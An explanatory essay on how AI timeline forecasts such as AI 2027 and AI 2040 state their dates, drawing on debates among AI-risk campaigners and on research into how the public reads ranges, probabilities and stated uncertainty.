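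On its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the group's mind about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The group also offered to bet against anyone who disputed a forecast. Such a bet needs a specific forecast, such as a superhuman coder in early 2027, because "AI may soon change everything" is too vague to bet against.

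This openness has already been useful. Without the dates they had put on benchmark scores and revenues, Lifland and Kokotajlo could not have calculated in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

However, they could have done all of this without a year in the title. The predictions they graded came from inside the story and would have been just as easy to check under another title. The year probably attracted more readers to the scenario, but it also gave those readers one date for everything in it.

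Most of the title year falls in the part of the story that the AI Futures Project trusted least. The group runs a four-hour role-playing exercise based on the scenario, and the exercise picks up the story in April 2027. According to the group, this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments will consider extreme moves after that.

### Leaving the year out

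Six days after *AI 2027* came out, Holly Elmore argued that people worried about AI should talk much less about dates. She leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for a pause in developing the most advanced AI models until it is safe to continue. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) wrote that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years. She thought a plan that has to change with every new forecast is too fragile, whereas a pause makes sense even if AI develops faster than expected.

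She also thought that dates do harm because people plan as if nothing after the median year matters. They abandon projects that would do the most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which are usually worse. Dates also frighten newcomers without helping them act, she thought, and in public people quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence behind it. Krishnan did something close to this four months later, when he declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong".

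Menon and Zhang's experiment gives her view some support. If a nearer year doesn't make people noticeably more in favour of new policies, campaigners lose little by leaving the year out.

Elmore agreed that a good estimate can guide people's own work and help with outreach, and she exempted *AI 2027* from her criticism. Todd, who writes about timelines for a general audience, replied that most people outside the field haven't heard the arguments for short timelines. Another commenter, tlevin, thought a specific forecast might help people who vaguely assume that AI is inevitable and that nothing can be done.

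tlevin's main objection was that the date determines who will make the important decisions. If they come before January 2029, the current US administration will make them, and PauseAI needs a strategy for dealing with it. A third commenter, calebp, thought a pause campaign depended heavily on timelines, because its leaders have to decide how fast to spend their money and whether to expect "warning shots", alarming incidents that might change public opinion, before it is too late.

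Davidmanheim, who sided with Elmore, wrote that if the country faces 90% unemployment or extinction, it needs the same policies whether that is five or seven years away. This is convincing when comparing five years with seven, but much less so when comparing five with forty. A country that paused AI forty years too early would give up decades of medical and economic benefits. Elmore is therefore also making a claim about timing when she calls the danger "too close", but nobody can check that claim.

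The discussion also raised researcher Carl Shulman's worry that pushing for a pause too early might spoil campaigners' chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that nobody can time such a campaign well, and that people will see a pause as the solution after a warning shot only if they have already heard of it. Another commenter supported her by citing research that US presidents gain influence, rather than use it up, when they win votes in Congress. That finding may not apply to a campaign that asks early, because such a campaign may lose.

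### Giving chances for several years

A forecaster can also publish the chance that AGI will arrive by each of several dates. In the invented distribution, that chance is 32% by the end of 2027, 67% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2034. Officials can then see how likely AGI is to catch them unprepared in the next year or so, which a median doesn't show.

It takes more than one year-end to settle such a forecast. If AGI arrives in 2029, the three probabilities get Brier scores of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.02, which average 0.08. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2034, the scores are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.72, which average 0.42. In the second case, the public could see the forecast do badly over seven years and would have good reason to trust the forecaster less by the end.

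The usual worry is that people find probabilities confusing or evasive. Psychologists have tested related formats on people who did not yet know the outcome, but not with AI dates or this exact list of chances.

#### Whether ranges help people decide

Weather research suggests that stating the uncertainty in a forecast doesn't have to leave people unable to act. Earlier work had shown that college students benefit more from a range with a stated probability than from a single value. In *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts*, Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka (2017) found that this advantage extended to a much wider group of people and did not depend on education. In Joslyn and Savelli's temperature experiment, participants who saw the 80% interval were more decisive than those who saw only one temperature, and better at spotting unreliable forecasts.

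It is less clear that people will follow the advice of a forecaster who gives a range. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) describe earlier findings on this as mixed.

#### Whether a wide range looks like ignorance

Climate forecasts show a problem with ranges. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments with 923 people in Norway, Britain and the United States. Participants compared forecasts from different teams of scientists. In one version, the first team expected temperatures to rise by 1.1 to 6.4°C by 2099, and the second expected 2.2 to 5.4°C. The first range contains the second, so it is at least as likely to be right.

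Yet when the researchers asked which forecast was more likely or more certain to be correct, only about 40% of people chose the wide range. About 25% chose the narrow one, and most of the others said the two were equal. When Løhre and colleagues removed the "equal" option in one experiment, most people chose the wide range. But when they asked which forecast conveyed more certainty, people mostly chose the narrow one.

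The 302 participants in that experiment also rated the team with the narrow range as more expert, by about one standard deviation, a large difference. Leaving out possibilities can apparently make a team look more knowledgeable. This may be part of the appeal of naming a single year, which is the narrowest range possible.

Explaining the logic didn't remove the preference. In a sixth experiment, 105 Oslo students read that a wide range makes it less certain what will happen but more certain that the forecast will be correct. They still found the link between a wide range and less certainty slightly more natural, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale.

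Many people would probably conclude from an 80% interval of 2026 to 2039 that the forecaster doesn't know when AGI will arrive. They would be right, but they might then turn to someone who sounds more certain without knowing any more.

Stating the probability seems to help. The climate ranges did not include probabilities, but in the flood experiment described earlier, participants saw them, and most called the geologist with the wide range more certain. Løhre and colleagues suggest giving people both a narrow and a wide range, though they admit this further complicates an already complicated message.

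#### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first online experiment, some participants read that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

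Across the online experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that people trusted information less after a vague admission of uncertainty than after a range. This is another reason the note added to *AI 2027* should have given the authors' medians as years.

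In the unemployment experiments, participants who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number about as much as those who saw no range. Those who saw only the range trusted it less. So a forecaster who gives a range should probably keep the median next to it. When van der Bles and colleagues added only the word "estimated", people did not find the figure more uncertain. Kokotajlo's "or so" in the New York Times may also not have made his forecast seem more uncertain.

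On the BBC website, some readers saw that the unemployment rate had risen to 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain, but readers trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as before. In an experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less from the start, but reacted to the stated uncertainty the same way as everyone else.

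According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25–49% of participants across several older studies of environmental risks took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

These results are only a rough guide to AI forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues tested statistics about the present, which many people may have thought were exact, and the ranges they tested did not span 14 years. But there is little evidence that stating a probability will ruin a forecaster's credibility.

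### One forecast written three ways

Suppose a reporter has one line of space for the invented forecast. The forecaster could offer any of these:

| Line | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster names 2027 for AGI | It is short and easy to remember | The 20% chance of arrival that year, and every other year |
| Even odds of AGI by early 2029, 80% range 2026 to 2039 | The middle of the forecast and its spread | The chance by the end of 2027 |
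| AGI: 32% chance by end of 2027, 67% by 2030, 85% by 2034 | The near-term risk, and how it grows | A single date to remember |

The first line is about half as long as the others, so the reporter will be tempted to use it. It is accurate but incomplete, and the evidence on "likely" amounts suggests many readers will put the chance of 2027 above 50%. It will also look wrong on January 1, 2028 in the 68% of cases where AGI hasn't arrived.

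If an editor cuts the second line in half, "Even odds of AGI by early 2029" is still true on its own. But if the same forecast is written as "AGI median: 2029 (80% range 2026 to 2039)", an editor who cuts the bracketed range and the technical word is left with "AGI: 2029". A forecaster can protect the probability by writing it in plain words next to the year.

The third line also makes sense when shortened, but the impression it gives depends on which part the editor keeps. "32% chance of AGI by end of 2027" sounds like an urgent warning, while "85% chance of AGI by 2034" sounds almost certain but comfortably far off. Two newspapers could seem to disagree if each printed a different one. Some readers may also take the three numbers as separate chances, when the 67% already includes the 32%. The forecaster can at least decide which number comes first, and for readers who have to prepare, it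 should be the one for the earliest year.

The third line would also be harder to turn into a headline about a seven-year delay when the forecast changes. If 2026 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the three chances become 23%, 63% and 83%. The near-term chance drops a good deal and the 2034 chance hardly moves, which fairly reflects how little the forecaster has learned.

If there is room for only one line, the best choice is probably a shortened version of the third, "One-in-three chance of AGI by end of 2027". It omits the later dates, but it is only about a dozen characters longer than the bare year, and anyone who quotes it in full will include the uncertainty.

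### Making the year a goal

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, another scenario with a year in its title. In its launch post, the group called the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", whereas it had described *AI 2027* as an attempt at accuracy and not a recommendation. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Timewell's explainer lists the alternatives the group also sketched, including sabotaging China, racing at full speed and halting indefinitely.

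A year named as a goal isn't proved wrong when it passes. People can debate whether 2040 is a good date to aim for, which is more useful than debating whether a forecaster was embarrassed. Naming a year also makes clear how long a delay governments are being asked to secure, while "slow down" could mean six months or a century.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't wait as long as possible. Arms treaties don't last forever. The START agreements between the United States and Russia held for a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years. A participating country might also hide a small share of its computer chips, which the group put at 1.5%, and use them to build dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train such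 AI on ordinary university hardware, which nobody could monitor. Alexander added that other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, grow during a long delay. These reasons support a delay of decades at most.

At least one early report conveyed the label's meaning correctly. Axios' *First look* (2026) called the scenario a "prescription" and reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo also presented the scenario as a proposal later that month, in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) wrote up.

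But even people who accept that 2040 isn't a prediction can be unsure what it is. It is partly a goal and partly, once again, the setting of a story. In 2040 in the story, once experts are confident that AI systems share human goals, humans give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards. Alexander wrote that the explosion comes so quickly "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems need until 2100 to be sure it is safe, people should give them that time.

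When the scenario came out, a consultant who had spent a year criticizing drafts for the group made this complaint at length. The group had paid for the criticism and asked for its publication, but did not review it. The consultant called the scenario an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation, and thought readers couldn't tell which parts the group wanted and which it had included for realism. The title was the most obvious example, because a handover to AI in 2040 might be the best future the group could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to win support for.

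The consultant wanted a much slower handover and had advised the group to remove every date after the agreement with China, because the pace from then on would depend on research and votes that nobody can predict. The consultant expected many people to see 2040 in the title and take away only that the group recommends giving AI control of the world by then. Opponents could then portray even cautious people as wanting rapid change.

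One commenter replied that the scenario's appendices and supplements explain which policies the group considers desirable and why the handover comes in 2040. Those explanations, like the footnote about medians in *AI 2027*, don't help people who see only the title. No one has surveyed the public about *AI 2040*, so the consultant's prediction about how people will interpret it is still a guess, though a plausible one after the headlines of January 2026.

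The group also still has to forecast when it names a goal year, because the value of aiming for 2040 depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive, which the scenario puts in 2030. Four months after publishing the scenario, the group concluded that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody slowed it down. If superintelligence followed in 2028, delaying it until 2040 would take twelve years of restraint instead of ten, and the two governments would have two fewer years to agree on the delay.
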